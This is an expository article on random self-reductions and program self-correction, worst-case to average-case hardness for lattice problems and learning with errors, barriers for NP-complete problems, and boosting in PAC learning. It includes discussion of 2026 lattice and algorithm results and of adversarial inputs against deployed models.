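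Two different polynomials of degree n agree at no more than n points. If someone queries m points and at most (m − n − 1)/2 answers are wrong, only one polynomial q of degree n can fit all the others. Berlekamp and Welch's 1986 algorithm finds q efficiently. It looks for a nonzero polynomial E that is zero wherever the answer is wrong. E(t) times the answer at t equals E(t)q(t) at every queried point, since both sides are zero where the answer is wrong. These equations are linear in the coefficients of E and of the product E·q, and dividing the product by E gives q. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare prove a version in which 51% of the values are correct and the degree is below a hundredth of the field size.

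For n = 10 and 111 points on the line, the algorithm can handle up to 50 wrong answers. On average 111ε answers are wrong, so the chance of 51 or more is at most 111ε/51, or about 2.2ε. This bound is below one half when ε is below about 23%. Making ten times as many calls per trial raises the tolerated error rate from 3% to 23%.

*Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions* (Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues, 1991) gave the first method that tolerates an error rate that does not shrink with n. Later work raised that rate to just under one half and then to nearly one, according to *Permanental Rank versus Determinantal Rank of Random Matrices over Finite Fields* (Ghasemi, Gross and Kopparty, 2025). All these results need a field that grows with n. Over a fixed small field, such as the integers modulo 3, the line has too few points, and nobody knows whether computing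 99% of permanents is as hard as computing all of them.

Once half the answers can be wrong, several polynomials may fit equally well. *Learning Polynomials with Queries*, by Goldreich, Rubinfeld and Sudan, gives an algorithm that lists every polynomial of a given degree that agrees with the program on some small share of inputs, though its running time is exponential in the degree. The user then needs other information to choose from the list. For a product Mx of a known matrix and a vector, Asadi and colleagues find a coordinate where two candidates differ and compute its correct value from the corresponding row of M. This eliminates at least one wrong candidate and takes about n steps, instead of the n² needed for the whole product.

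### Discrete logarithms

The discrete logarithm problem, finding y from g and h = g^y, shows that a random self-reduction doesn't need polynomials. When the powers of g run through all N elements of the group, the reduction draws r at random from 0 to N − 1 and runs the solver on h·g^r. This equals g^(y+r), a uniformly random element of the group, so the solver succeeds on it at its average rate. If the solver returns y + r, subtracting r modulo N gives y.

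For example, the powers of 2 modulo 11 include all ten nonzero numbers. To find the logarithm of 9, the reduction draws r = 7 and multiplies 9 by 2^7, which gives 8 modulo 11. The solver returns 3, because 2^3 = 8, so the logarithm of 9 is 3 − 7, which is 6 modulo 10. This is correct because 2^6 = 64, which is 9 modulo 11.

The user can check any answer with one more exponentiation, so they can repeat until an answer passes instead of taking a vote. A solver that is right only 1% of the time needs 100 attempts on average, and the chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is about 1 in 23,000.

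### What the examples have in common

These self-corrections depend on four conditions:

- The user knows an algebraic relation that connects the answer at x with the answers at the queries.
- Each query by itself has a distribution that doesn't depend on x, and the solver is accurate on that distribution.
- The solver is fixed before the random draw, and nobody can adapt it afterwards.
- The error rate is below a threshold that depends on the number of queries.

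The three-bit table also shows what happens when the relation is false. Suppose the function is parity except at 101, where the right answer is 1. Then P is correct on all eight inputs, but the vote still returns 0 at 101, replacing P's correct answer with a wrong one. P's answers are the same in both cases, so telling an error from an exception requires knowledge of the function.

Beaver and Feigenbaum construct a relation for any yes-or-no function of n bits by extending the function to a polynomial of degree at most n over a field with more than n elements. For instance, "x₁ and x₂" becomes x₁x₂, and "x₁ or x₂" becomes x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. The random-line method works for this polynomial, but its queries contain arbitrary field elements instead of bits, and a program that classifies bit strings can't answer them. Computing the answers from the original function can take 2^n steps.

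If the queries stay close to x, a small cluster of errors can make the vote wrong. Suppose P is wrong on every string of 100 bits that differs from x* in at most ten places. These are fewer than one in 10^16 of all strings, so no test on random inputs will find one. If the user only draws strings u with at most ten ones, P(x* + u) is wrong every time, so the vote is unanimous for the wrong answer.

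A query can also depend on the input in a less obvious way. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates self-correction with a program for addition modulo n that is wrong on 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the corrector draws a random u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the results. The chance that any of the three calls is wrong is at most 45%, so a majority vote over repeated runs succeeds. But this assumes that the errors fall on independently random inputs. If someone instead made the program wrong whenever the first number is x*, only one pair in n would be affected, but the call that computes x* + u would fail for every u.

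Small deviations from the right distribution do less harm. Corson shows that if the queries hit no input more than α times as often as the solver's test distribution does, the solver's error rate on the queries is at most αε, where ε is its error rate on the test distribution. No such bound holds if the queries reach inputs that the test distribution never produces.

Disguising the input can also take too long. In a system of n linear equations Mx = y, one can hide y by adding Mz for a random vector z, then subtract z from the solution. This takes about n² steps. Multiplying M by a random matrix would hide M as well, but this takes about as long as solving the system. Couteau and colleagues therefore change M through a series of small random updates that take about n² steps each. From almost every starting matrix, these updates soon lead to one that the solver can handle. The exceptional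 matrices in their theorem are those for which this isn't guaranteed.

The order of events matters because someone who knows the random draws in advance can plant errors at the inputs the trials will use. Suppose the user's random number generator is predictable and will produce the 100-bit strings u₁ to u₅₁. A program that is wrong only at these 51 inputs has an error rate of about 4 in 10^29, yet all 51 trials fail for almost every x.

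A solver with memory causes a similar problem. Each query alone reveals nothing about x, but the two queries, u and x + u, add up to x. The operator of a remote service could make it answer wrongly whenever two successive queries add up to x*, which random test inputs would almost never do. Feigenbaum and Fortnow discuss schemes that send each query to a separate solver. If the solvers can't communicate, each receives no information about x beyond its length.

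The threshold is also a real limit. Let P compute "x₁ and x₂", and suppose the user knows only that the true function is linear. P agrees with the linear function x₁ on 75% of inputs, and with x₂ also on 75%. These two functions differ at the input 10, where P(10 + u) + P(u) equals the second bit of u, so the vote is tied. No other way of combining P's answers could determine which function is the true one, because P would be the same program in both cases.

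A solver that says "don't know" instead of giving wrong answers can fail on more inputs and still be corrected. Any trial in which it answers both queries gives the correct result, so no vote is needed. If it says "don't know" on 40% of inputs, at least 20% of trials succeed, and the chance that 51 trials all fail is at most about 1 in 90,000.

### No input is much harder than a typical one

If a program computes a linear function in time T on 90% of inputs, the self-corrector computes it on any input in about 102 T, with a failure probability of at most about 1 in 10,000. So no rare input can take a million times as long as a typical one, at least if the algorithm may use random numbers. For permanents of 10 × 10 matrices, with a solver that is right on all but 1/33 of matrices, plain interpolation needs 167 trials of 11 calls each to reach the same reliability. In general, according to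 Feigenbaum and Fortnow, a function whose self-reduction makes uniformly random queries is as hard on average as in the worst case, up to polynomial factors.

Other problems can have rare hard inputs. Zhao gives the example of 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether certain logical formulas can be true. For some natural distributions, efficient programs can usually decide a random formula, but 3SAT is NP-complete and few people expect an efficient program for every formula. An attacker can search for hard formulas. *Quantum Worst-Case to Average-Case Reduction for Matrix-Vector Multiplication* (2025) notes that a solver with an average success rate of α may succeed on some inputs with a probability of only α/n. Running a randomised solver repeatedly may therefore not help with hard inputs. With a random self-reduction, the solver's average success rate applies to the queries for every input.

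The equivalence also limits what a trained model can achieve. A self-corrector could correct a trained model as well as a handwritten program, but if a function is hard in the worst case, as researchers widely believe the permanent over a large field is, no efficient model will be accurate enough to correct. Cryptographers make a similar argument for lattice problems, using a different kind of reduction.

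## Which hard problems have such reductions, and which probably do not?

Most of the worst-case to average-case reductions that cryptographers rely on are for lattice problems. These reductions use a solver for one problem to solve a different one, whereas the self-corrections for linear functions and the permanent use a program for a function to compute the same function on other inputs.

### Short vectors in lattices

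A lattice is the set of all sums of whole-number multiples of n fixed vectors, which are called a basis. The same lattice has many bases. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) generate the square grid in the plane, and so do (1, 0) and (1000, 1). Finding a short nonzero vector from a basis of long ones is easy in the plane, but in several hundred dimensions nobody knows an efficient way to find one that is even roughly as short as the shortest.

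In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved that finding short vectors in certain random lattices is as hard as approximating them in every lattice. Ajtai (1998), in *Worst-Case Complexity, Average-Case Complexity and Lattice Problems*, describes the random instances. Each consists of m vectors u₁, …, u_m, whose n entries are uniformly random integers from 0 to q − 1. The solver has to find integers h₁, …, h_m, not all zero, with

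h₁u₁ + h₂u₂ + … + h_m u_m ≡ 0 (mod q),

such that the vector h = (h₁, …, h_m) has length at most n. The solutions form a lattice in m dimensions, so this amounts to finding a short vector in a random lattice. Here m is about n log n and q is a fixed power of n. The limit on the length makes the problem hard, because h = (q, 0, …, 0) always solves the equation.

For q = 11 and the vectors (3, 7), (5, 1), (9, 4) and (10, 0), the first, third and fourth add up to (22, 11), which is (0, 0) modulo 11, so h = (1, 0, 1, 1) is a short solution. Whoever creates an instance can plant such a solution by drawing all vectors but the last at random, adding up a random selection of them, and choosing the last vector to cancel the sum. Ajtai shows that the result is statistically almost identical to m independent random vectors. A user can therefore publish a random instance and keep a solution secret.

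Now suppose that an efficient program finds a short h for at least half of these instances. Ajtai's theorem turns it into an efficient randomised algorithm that takes any n-dimensional lattice and, except with a probability that is exponentially small in the length of the input,

- estimates the length of the shortest nonzero vector to within a factor n^c, for some constant c;
- finds a basis whose longest vector is at most n^c times as long as it has to be;
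- finds the shortest vector itself if every vector up to n^c times as long is parallel to it.

A program with a success rate of one over any fixed power of n is enough, though the algorithm then takes longer than it would with a program that succeeds half the time.

### Hiding a lattice with noise

The reduction has to turn an arbitrary lattice into instances that look completely random. It does this by adding noise, as a self-corrector adds a random r to its input x.

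The basis vectors of the lattice span a box, and copies of this box tile the space. A point drawn from a bell curve around the origin lands in one of these boxes. Its position within that box reveals where the lattice points are if the curve is narrow, but is almost uniform if the curve is wide. For lattice points one unit apart on a line, a bell curve with density proportional to exp(−πx²/r²) leaves a deviation from uniformity of up to 9% at width r = 1. The deviation is below 0.001% at r = 2 and about one in a trillion at r = 3. The smoothing parameter of a lattice is, roughly, the width at which the deviation becomes negligible.

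With noise of this kind, the reduction works as follows:

1. Draw a noise vector y that is slightly wider than the smoothing parameter, and subtract a lattice vector w to move it into the box of the known basis.
2. Divide each side of the box into q equal parts, and record which of the q^n small cells contains the point. The record is a vector u of n integers from 0 to q − 1, and it is almost uniformly random whatever the lattice is.
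3. Repeat this m times and give u₁, …, u_m to the solver, which returns a short h.
4. Let eᵢ be the distance and direction from the corner of the i-th cell to the point inside it, and output the sum of all hᵢ(yᵢ − eᵢ).

The output is a lattice vector. Each yᵢ − eᵢ is a lattice vector plus the corner of a cell, and the corners, weighted by the hᵢ, add up to a lattice vector because the sum of the hᵢuᵢ is divisible by q. The output is short because the hᵢ, the noise and the cells are all small. The solver can't force the output to be zero, since it is given only the cells and many noise vectors lead to the same cell.

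If the known basis is much longer than necessary, the output is shorter than the basis vectors. The algorithm puts such outputs into the basis and repeats until the basis is within a factor n^c of the best possible. Later queries depend on earlier answers, so this reduction is adaptive.

### Learning with errors

In 2005 Oded Regev proved a similar theorem for a learning problem. Someone holds a secret vector s of n integers modulo a prime p and publishes examples (a, b), where a is uniformly random and

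b = a₁s₁ + … + a_n s_n + e (mod p)

for a small random error e. The task is to find s. With p = 11 and s = (3, 5), for instance, a = (2, 7) gives 41, which is 8 modulo 11, and an error of 1 makes b equal to 9. This is the learning with errors problem, or LWE.

Without the errors, n independent examples would be enough, because elimination would solve the linear equations. But elimination adds and subtracts equations, so their errors accumulate. The effect is easiest to calculate for p = 2, where an error flips the bit b. If each equation is wrong with probability 10%, a sum of 50 equations is right with probability 50.0007%, barely better than guessing.

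*On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* (Regev, 2024, a revision of the 2005 paper) states the theorem for errors drawn from a bell curve of width αp, where αp > 2√n. If an efficient algorithm solves LWE with these errors, then an efficient quantum algorithm can estimate the length of the shortest vector and find n short, linearly independent vectors in every n-dimensional lattice, both to within a factor of about n/α. In Regev's encryption scheme, p is about n² and the approximation factor is about n^1.5.

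An attacker who can solve LWE for a small fraction of secrets can solve it for all of them. Given examples with secret s, the attacker can draw a random vector t and add a₁t₁ + … + a_n t_n to the b of each example, which turns them into examples with secret s + t. The new secret is uniformly random, so repeating this with new choices of t will eventually give one that the attacker can find, and subtracting t gives s. This is a random self-reduction like those of the previous section. Regev also shows that telling LWE examples from pairs with a random b is as hard as finding s.

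Regev's reduction needs a quantum computer for only one step. In that step, the LWE solver makes it possible to find the lattice point nearest to a given point x that is very close to the lattice. This seems useless on an ordinary computer, because the only apparent way to produce such an x is to add a little noise to a lattice point y, and then the answer, y, is already known. A quantum computer can use the answer to erase y from its memory, which leaves the quantum state that the next step needs. Chris Peikert later found a different use for the solver that works on ordinary computers. If the solver can remove noise of a certain size, the lattice can't have vectors much shorter than that, so testing several sizes gives an estimate of the shortest length. The first version of Peikert's reduction needed either an exponentially large p or a less standard assumption about lattices, and it covered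 only the first of Regev's two lattice problems.

### Who draws the instance

Worst-case hardness alone does not protect a user of cryptography, as the cryptosystem of Even, Yacobi and Lempel showed. The same problem affects RSA, an encryption method that is insecure if an attacker can factor a large number that the user publishes. Users create this number by multiplying two random primes and assume that it is hard to factor. Cai and Cusick (1999) point out that even a proof that factoring is hard in the worst case would not guarantee that these users' own keys are secure.

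Ajtai's and Regev's theorems guarantee that random instances are hard to solve, provided that the underlying lattice problems are hard in the worst case. The user draws a random instance, and an attacker who could solve even a small share of such instances could solve every instance of the lattice problem. The survey *Lattice-based Cryptography* notes that almost all other cryptographic constructions rest on an average-case assumption.

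The guarantee can hold even when the attacker chooses inputs. *Collision-Free Hashing from Lattice Problems* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Halevi, 1996) uses Ajtai's construction as a hash function, which compresses a long string of bits into a short fingerprint. The fingerprint of x₁, …, x_m is the sum of the xᵢuᵢ modulo q. If an attacker finds two different strings with the same fingerprint, subtracting one from the other gives a short solution h, with entries −1, 0 and 1. Many such pairs exist, and the attacker may search among all strings, but finding a pair means solving the random instance u₁, …, u_m that the defender drew.

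With a deployed classifier, by contrast, the attacker supplies the instance and the defender's model has to solve it. The lattice theorems would help the defender only if the defender had a solver that worked on random instances, and the same theorems give reason to believe that no efficient solver exists. Choosing the model's weights at random doesn't guarantee that its errors are hard to find either, unless someone can prove that finding one requires solving a hard random problem.

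### Attacks that use machine learning

A model that breaks only a small fraction of random keys can still be useful to an attacker. If a messaging service has a million users and the attacker can break 0.1% of random keys, they can read the messages of about a thousand people. Wrong guesses do little harm, because anyone can check a guess for the secret s by computing the errors it implies and seeing whether they are all small.

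Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to attack LWE by predicting b from a. Even a network that does only somewhat better than chance can reveal the secret s, because changing one entry of a tends to change the prediction only if the matching entry of s isn't zero. Preparing the training examples takes the most effort in practice, and *TAPAS* (2025) provides ready-made datasets.

In *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (2024), Wenger, Saxena and colleagues tried such an attack at the size of ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of the US government's standard for agreeing on encryption keys. At this size, the secret has 512 entries and the modulus has 12 bits. A learned attack and a related statistical one recovered secrets in 28 to 36 hours, while a standard lattice attack found none in more than 1,100 hours. But these secrets had only 9 to 11 nonzero entries. A real ML-KEM-512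 secret has about 350, and the chance that a random one has 11 or fewer is below one in 10^200.

The learned attacks succeed on average over a distribution of very sparse secrets, which the ML-KEM standard doesn't use. Shifting the secret by a random vector doesn't extend these attacks to other secrets, because it produces dense secrets, on which the attacks fail. These results are a reason to avoid sparse secrets, which designers sometimes choose to speed up computation, but they don't threaten ML-KEM.

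### Why NP-complete problems are different

Cryptographers would prefer to assume only that P ≠ NP, which is weaker than assuming that lattice problems are hard. Ajtai notes that nobody can derive the hardness of the lattice problems in the theorem from P ≠ NP. Finding the exact shortest vector is NP-hard, at least under randomised reductions, but the theorem concerns approximations within a factor n^c. The version with a unique shortest vector is unlikely to be NP-hard once c exceeds 1/2.

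There is evidence that NP-complete problems have no reductions of the simplest kind, which are non-adaptive, meaning that all queries are fixed before any is answered. Feigenbaum and Fortnow showed in 1993 that if an NP-complete problem had a non-adaptive random self-reduction, short certificates would exist for "no" answers as well as for "yes" answers.

Their argument can be described as a conversation between a checker and an untrusted helper with unlimited computing power. The helper tries to convince the checker that no assignment of variables makes a 3SAT formula x true. Suppose for simplicity that the reduction makes one query, and that the answer to 30% of random queries is "yes".

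1. The checker runs the reduction 1,000 times with fresh coin flips and sends all the queries to the helper.
2. The helper answers each query and adds a certificate to every "yes", so it can lie only by answering "no" when the truth is "yes".
3. The checker expects about 300 certificates and rejects if it receives fewer than 260.

The true number of "yes" queries will almost always be between 260 and 340. An honest helper therefore passes, and a dishonest one can lie on at most about 80 of the 1,000 queries, too few to change the result of a majority vote over the runs. With more queries per run, the checker needs more runs, but the same counting works.

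The checker needs to know the 30%, which depends only on the length of the formula. NP/poly is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that an efficient algorithm can check, given a short piece of advice for each input length. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have certificates. The argument shows that coNP would be contained in NP/poly.

If coNP were contained in NP/poly, the polynomial hierarchy (PH) would collapse. PH extends NP to questions with more layers of "there is" and "for every". For example, asking whether there is a smaller circuit that gives the same output as a given circuit for every input takes two layers. Most researchers believe that each additional layer makes harder questions possible, but if PH collapsed in this way, three layers would be enough to express every question in it.

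The counting argument fails for adaptive reductions because a false answer can change the next query, so the checker no longer knows how many "yes" answers to expect.

Feigenbaum and Fortnow's argument also does not cover non-adaptive reductions whose query distribution depends on x. Bogdanov and Trevisan covered most of these cases in 2006. As Goldberg and colleagues summarise the result, a non-adaptive self-corrector for an NP-complete problem, under any distribution that an efficient program can sample, would again put coNP inside NP/poly.

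Although the permanent is at least as hard as every problem in NP and has a non-adaptive random self-reduction, it doesn't contradict these results, because its values have no known short certificates and the helper could lie in both directions. The self-reduction means that a program that computes most permanents over a large enough field could be used to solve every problem in NP, but this doesn't imply that any problem in NP is hard on average.

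A weaker connection holds for NP-complete problems. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma proved in 2007 that if some problem in NP has no efficient randomised algorithm, then for every efficient algorithm there is an efficient way to sample inputs on which it often errs. The question of whether the algorithm fails on some formula that can be made true is itself in NP, so one can run the algorithm on that question and use its answers to find an input on which it fails.

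Cryptographers can't use this result directly, because they need one distribution that is hard for every attacker, and here the distribution depends on the algorithm. But a deployed model is a fixed algorithm, and an attacker can study it before choosing inputs. If the model's task is NP-complete and NP has no efficient algorithms, an attacker can feasibly generate inputs that the model gets wrong.

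### Using the solver as a program

The barriers do not rule out reductions that use more than the solver's answers. Shuichi Hirahara found one in 2018 for a problem about compression. The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, while a typical random string has none much shorter than itself.

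Suppose an efficient errorless heuristic recognises most random strings as incompressible. To test a particular string x, the reduction combines x with short random seeds to produce longer strings and runs the heuristic on them.

- If x has a short program, then so does every string produced from it, because one needs only that program and the seed. The heuristic never gives a wrong answer, so it never calls any of them incompressible.
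- If the heuristic behaves differently on these strings than on random ones, one can use it to reconstruct x from a short description. So if x has no short description, the heuristic has to call most of the strings incompressible.

The test works for every x, up to a gap in the lengths and running times. The second step makes the reduction non-black-box, because the description of x includes the heuristic's code and has to run in limited time. The proof therefore works only if the heuristic is an efficient program. A black-box reduction would have to work with any solver, including one that no efficient program could simulate.

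In 2021 Hirahara used this idea to say something about all of PH. If every problem in PH is easy on average, under every distribution that an efficient program can sample, then every problem in PH has an algorithm that solves all inputs of length n in time

2^(O(n/log n)).

Ignoring the constant in the O notation, this is 2^100 steps for n = 1,000, whereas trying all strings of length n would take 2^1000.

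The n/log n in the exponent comes from a counting argument. The algorithm in the proof finds the certificate for an input x by searching through short programs. It has to search programs of length up to roughly the number of bits by which the shortest program for x shrinks when programs get more time. For most random inputs the shortest program hardly shrinks, so the search is fast. For the worst inputs, the proof uses a series of time limits, each a fixed power of the one before. About log n such limits fit below 2^(n/log n). The total shrinkage across them is at most about n bits, so between some two neighbouring limits the shortest program shrinks by at most about n/log n bits, and the search can use those two limits.

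Hirahara's theorem is the first major step in decades towards ruling out Heuristica, Impagliazzo's world in which NP is hard only in the worst case. It doesn't rule Heuristica out, because it assumes that all of PH, not only NP, is easy on average, and the worst-case algorithms it gives may take far more than polynomial time. The theorem also can't make an individual model reliable, because one accurate model for one task falls far short of the assumption.

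Goldberg and colleagues asked in October 2026 what it would take to get polynomial time in the conclusion. They proved that this is equivalent to a statement about compression. Both sides of the statement concern telling two kinds of strings apart:

| Version | Strings to accept | Strings to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gap | A program of length s prints the string in t steps | No program of about that length prints it even in t^c steps |
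| Mild gap | A program of length s prints the string in t steps | No program of about that length prints it in t + n^c steps |

The programs may use random bits and call a solver for any problem in PH. For strings of 1,000 bits, with t = 10^9 and c = 2, the strings to reject in the standard version have no short program even when the limit is 10^18 steps. In the mild version the limit is only 10^9 + 10^6 steps, so the strings to reject are much harder to tell apart from the strings to accept.

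PH is easy on average exactly when there is an efficient algorithm for the standard gap, and easy in the worst case exactly when there is one for the mild gap. Proving that the first algorithm implies the second would rule out the PH version of Heuristica, and any proof that rules it out must establish this implication. Goldberg and colleagues can already remove the gap in running time completely if the algorithms need to be right only on average.

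Goldberg and colleagues also show why the worst-case step is difficult. Many proofs in complexity theory relativise, meaning they remain valid if every program gets access to the same extra black box. They describe a black box that makes the standard gap easy but leaves the mild gap hard. Any proof that the mild gap is easy if the standard gap is easy therefore has to use techniques that don't relativise, and researchers have relatively few of these. The proof that average-case easiness makes the standard gap easy does relativise, so the difficulty lies entirely in the step from the standard gap to the mild one.

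### When the premise changes

A reduction proves that one problem is hard if another is, but the hardness of that other problem is still an assumption. Several of these assumptions were challenged in the second half of 2026.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices that an internal version of its model Claude had produced. One contains a quantum algorithm for certain problems on module lattices and some module versions of LWE. Module lattices have additional algebraic structure, which standards such as ML-KEM use to make keys smaller and computation faster. According to KIberblick's *KI und Kryptografie* (2026), the algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, only slightly slower than polynomial, if the degree of the structure grows while a second parameter, the rank, stays the same.

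The module versions of LWE have their own worst-case to average-case reductions from problems on module lattices. Where the new algorithm is fast, those problems no longer provide evidence that random instances are hard for quantum computers. ML-KEM scales differently, keeping the degree fixed at 256 and raising the rank for more security. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers who saw the papers in advance, concludes that the algorithm would need vastly more computation against ML-KEM than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports the group's estimate of far more than 2^1000 operations.

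Experts disagree about how reassuring this is. KIberblick quotes Peikert, who points out that the computation the attack needs grows faster than exponentially with the rank, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who is uneasy because the rank of ML-KEM-512 is only 2. Aaronson thinks it is protected mainly by an enormous constant factor, and researchers have often managed to shrink such factors. For lattices without the additional structure, CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better attack and that other results in the papers strengthen their theoretical foundation.

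Even before these papers, the theorems did not cover the parameters in use. Regev's condition αp > 2√n requires errors with a typical size of about 45 for n = 512, while the errors in an ML-KEM-512 key lie between −3 and 3. Designers choose such parameters by estimating how much computation the best known attacks need. The reduction is evidence that the general design has no basic flaw, but it does not establish how many operations are needed to break a particular key.

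Reductions can also turn an attack on one problem into an attack on another. In August 2026, *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026) announced an algorithm for a quantum computing problem, DCP, that at first seems unrelated to lattices. Lattice problems and LWE are known to reduce to DCP, so the algorithm would also have broken unstructured LWE. Within days, *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP* (Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry, 2026) proved that the algorithm can't work, however one analyses it, because it makes too little use of the information it measures.

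Two other assumptions have been disproved. The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero, and the all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The obvious algorithms take time n² and n³, and researchers had conjectured that no algorithm could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995, with a proof that originated from an Anthropic model.

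Ball, Rosen and colleagues used both conjectures in *Average-Case Fine-Grained Hardness* (2017). They encoded each problem as a low-degree polynomial. A program that quickly evaluates the polynomial on most random points could then be used to solve every instance of the original problem quickly. So if 3SUM needs n² time, evaluating its polynomial on random points needs about n² time too.

This implication is still true, but its premise is false. The reduction preserves the exponent, so if the best possible exponent for 3SUM turns out to be 1.99, evaluating the polynomial on average also needs an exponent of about 1.99. The evidence for average-case hardness is therefore slightly weaker quantitatively. The new algorithm does not make evaluating the polynomials any faster, because the reduction goes only from 3SUM to the polynomial. The practical effect is negligible for now, because even without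 any overhead, an exponent of 1.9992 would halve the running time only once lists reach about 2^1250 numbers. A third polynomial in the same paper encodes the problem of finding two bit strings with no 1 in the same position, and its hardness depends on neither conjecture.

The proof of VP ≠ VNP turned an assumption about the permanent into a theorem, but only for arithmetic circuits, which add and multiply ordinary numbers.

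For such circuits, average-case hardness follows almost immediately. An arithmetic circuit always computes some polynomial, and two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most a fraction d/N of inputs if each entry is chosen at random from N numbers. For example, if a circuit has degree at most a million, the entries come from a billion integers, and the circuit doesn't compute the permanent exactly, then it is right on at most 0.1% of matrices. The theorem implies that for any polynomial limit on circuit size, there are infinitely many matrix sizes at which no circuit within the limit is exact. It follows, without any unproven assumptions, that at these sizes every circuit within the limit and of degree at most a million fails on at least 99.9% of random matrices.

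Ordinary programs, including those that run neural networks, can do more than arithmetic circuits because they can compare numbers, branch and work on individual bits. VP ≠ VNP does not imply that such programs fail to compute permanents, either in the worst case or modulo a prime, where the random-line method applies. The average-case hardness of the permanent for these programs still depends on an unproved worst-case assumption.

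## Can a learning algorithm's average-case guarantee be strengthened?

A distribution-free PAC learner succeeds for every input distribution and every target function in its class, but its hypothesis may be wrong on a fraction ε of test inputs. Many learners guarantee less because they need uniformly random inputs or succeed only for most targets. Learning theorists have found ways to strengthen the guarantee in all three respects. Boosting strengthens it for test inputs by combining hypotheses that barely beat guessing into one that is right on every point of a given list.

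### A vote that is right on every point

Suppose m points have known yes-or-no labels and, for every way of distributing weight over them, some available hypothesis is right on at least 1/2 + γ of the weight. For example, there might be three points and three hypotheses, each wrong on only one point, and each on a different one. The lightest point carries at most a third of the weight, so the hypothesis that is wrong there is right on at least two thirds, and γ is 1/6. Two of the three hypotheses are right at each point, so a majority vote labels every point correctly.

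A PAC learner responds to a distribution, whereas an attacker responds to the finished hypothesis. The general argument switches between these orders using John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. The theorem applies to a game in which one player picks one of the m points, the other picks a hypothesis, and the second player wins if the hypothesis is right on that point. By assumption, if the first player announces a distribution over the points, the second can respond with a hypothesis that wins with probability at least 1/2 + γ. The theorem implies that the second player can do equally well by announcing a distribution over hypotheses first. So for every one of the m points, a hypothesis drawn from that distribution is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ.

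Now draw T hypotheses from this distribution and take a majority vote. By Hoeffding's inequality, the vote is wrong on any given point with probability at most exp(−2γ²T). Adding this up over all points gives

Pr[the vote is wrong on at least one point] ≤ m · exp(−2γ²T),

which is below 1 once T exceeds ln m/(2γ²). Some choice of T hypotheses must therefore be right on all m points.

With γ = 0.1, each hypothesis only has to be right on 60% of the weight. About 690 hypotheses are then enough for a million points, and about 4,440 are enough for all 2^128 strings of 128 bits, because T grows only with the logarithm of m.

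The minimax theorem shows that such a vote exists, and boosting constructs it:

1. Give all m points equal weight.
2. Run the learner on the weighted points to get a hypothesis that is right on at least 1/2 + γ of the weight.
3. Multiply the weight of every point it got right by (1/2 − γ)/(1/2 + γ), which is 2/3 for γ = 0.1.
4. Return to step 2. After slightly more than ln m/(2γ²) rounds, output the majority vote of all the hypotheses.

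If a hypothesis was right on exactly 60% of the weight, step 3 shrinks that 60% to 40%, which equals the weight of the points the hypothesis got wrong. The same hypothesis would now do no better than guessing, so the learner has to find a different one. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, chooses the factor in step 3 based on each hypothesis's accuracy.

Because the weights change in every round, the learner must work on distributions that are not fixed in advance. A learner that works only on uniformly random inputs may fail in the second round. Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that if a class has an efficient distribution-free learner, it also has one whose running time grows only polynomially with 1/ε, but that this does not hold for learning under the uniform distribution.

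The other allowance in PAC learning, the probability δ of an unlucky sample, is easier to reduce. One can run the learner 20 times, with fresh examples each time, and keep the hypothesis that does best on a separate test set. If each run fails with probability 10%, all 20 fail with probability 10^(−20).

### Why nobody can find the vote for all inputs

The m points in the minimax argument can be all 2^n possible inputs rather than a sample. So if a class has an efficient distribution-free learner, then for every target in the class, some reasonably small vote of efficient hypotheses is right on every input, including any that an attacker picks.

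Robert Schapire used this in 1990 to show that some classes have no such learner. His result concerns Boolean circuits, which are networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates. As *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) summarises it, no efficient algorithm can learn a class that contains all functions with small circuits and also some without. If one could, the vote would be a small circuit for a function that has none.

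For a learnable task, then, there is a small program that is always right, but it is hard to find. Boosting needs a label for every point on its list, and in practice that list is a sample. Suppose the sample contains a billion examples, γ is 0.1 and each hypothesis fits into 1,000 bits. The vote then combines about 1,040 hypotheses and takes up about a million bits. With 99.9% confidence, the PAC bound for hypotheses that agree with all the examples puts the error rate below about 0.07%. The vote is right on every example in the sample, but an attacker can look for errors outside it.

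To reduce the error rate further, the booster needs inputs that the vote still gets wrong. If it can only draw from D, finding one takes about 1/ε labelled draws on average, as in testing. If only one of the 2^128 strings is wrong and D is uniform, a computer that checked a billion strings a second would take roughly 10^22 years to find it.

More computing power for training wouldn't strengthen the guarantee. Suppose the target function is either 0 everywhere or 0 everywhere except at a single secret point, where it is 1. Unless that point is in the sample, the examples are the same in both cases, so even an algorithm with unlimited time can't determine which function it is learning. A model that always answers 0 has a negligible error rate, but an attacker who knows the secret point can make it fail every time.

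A defender who can find errors faster than by random draws can add those errors to the list. KataGo's developers did something similar when they added ring positions to its training, but attackers then won with positions that weren't on the list.

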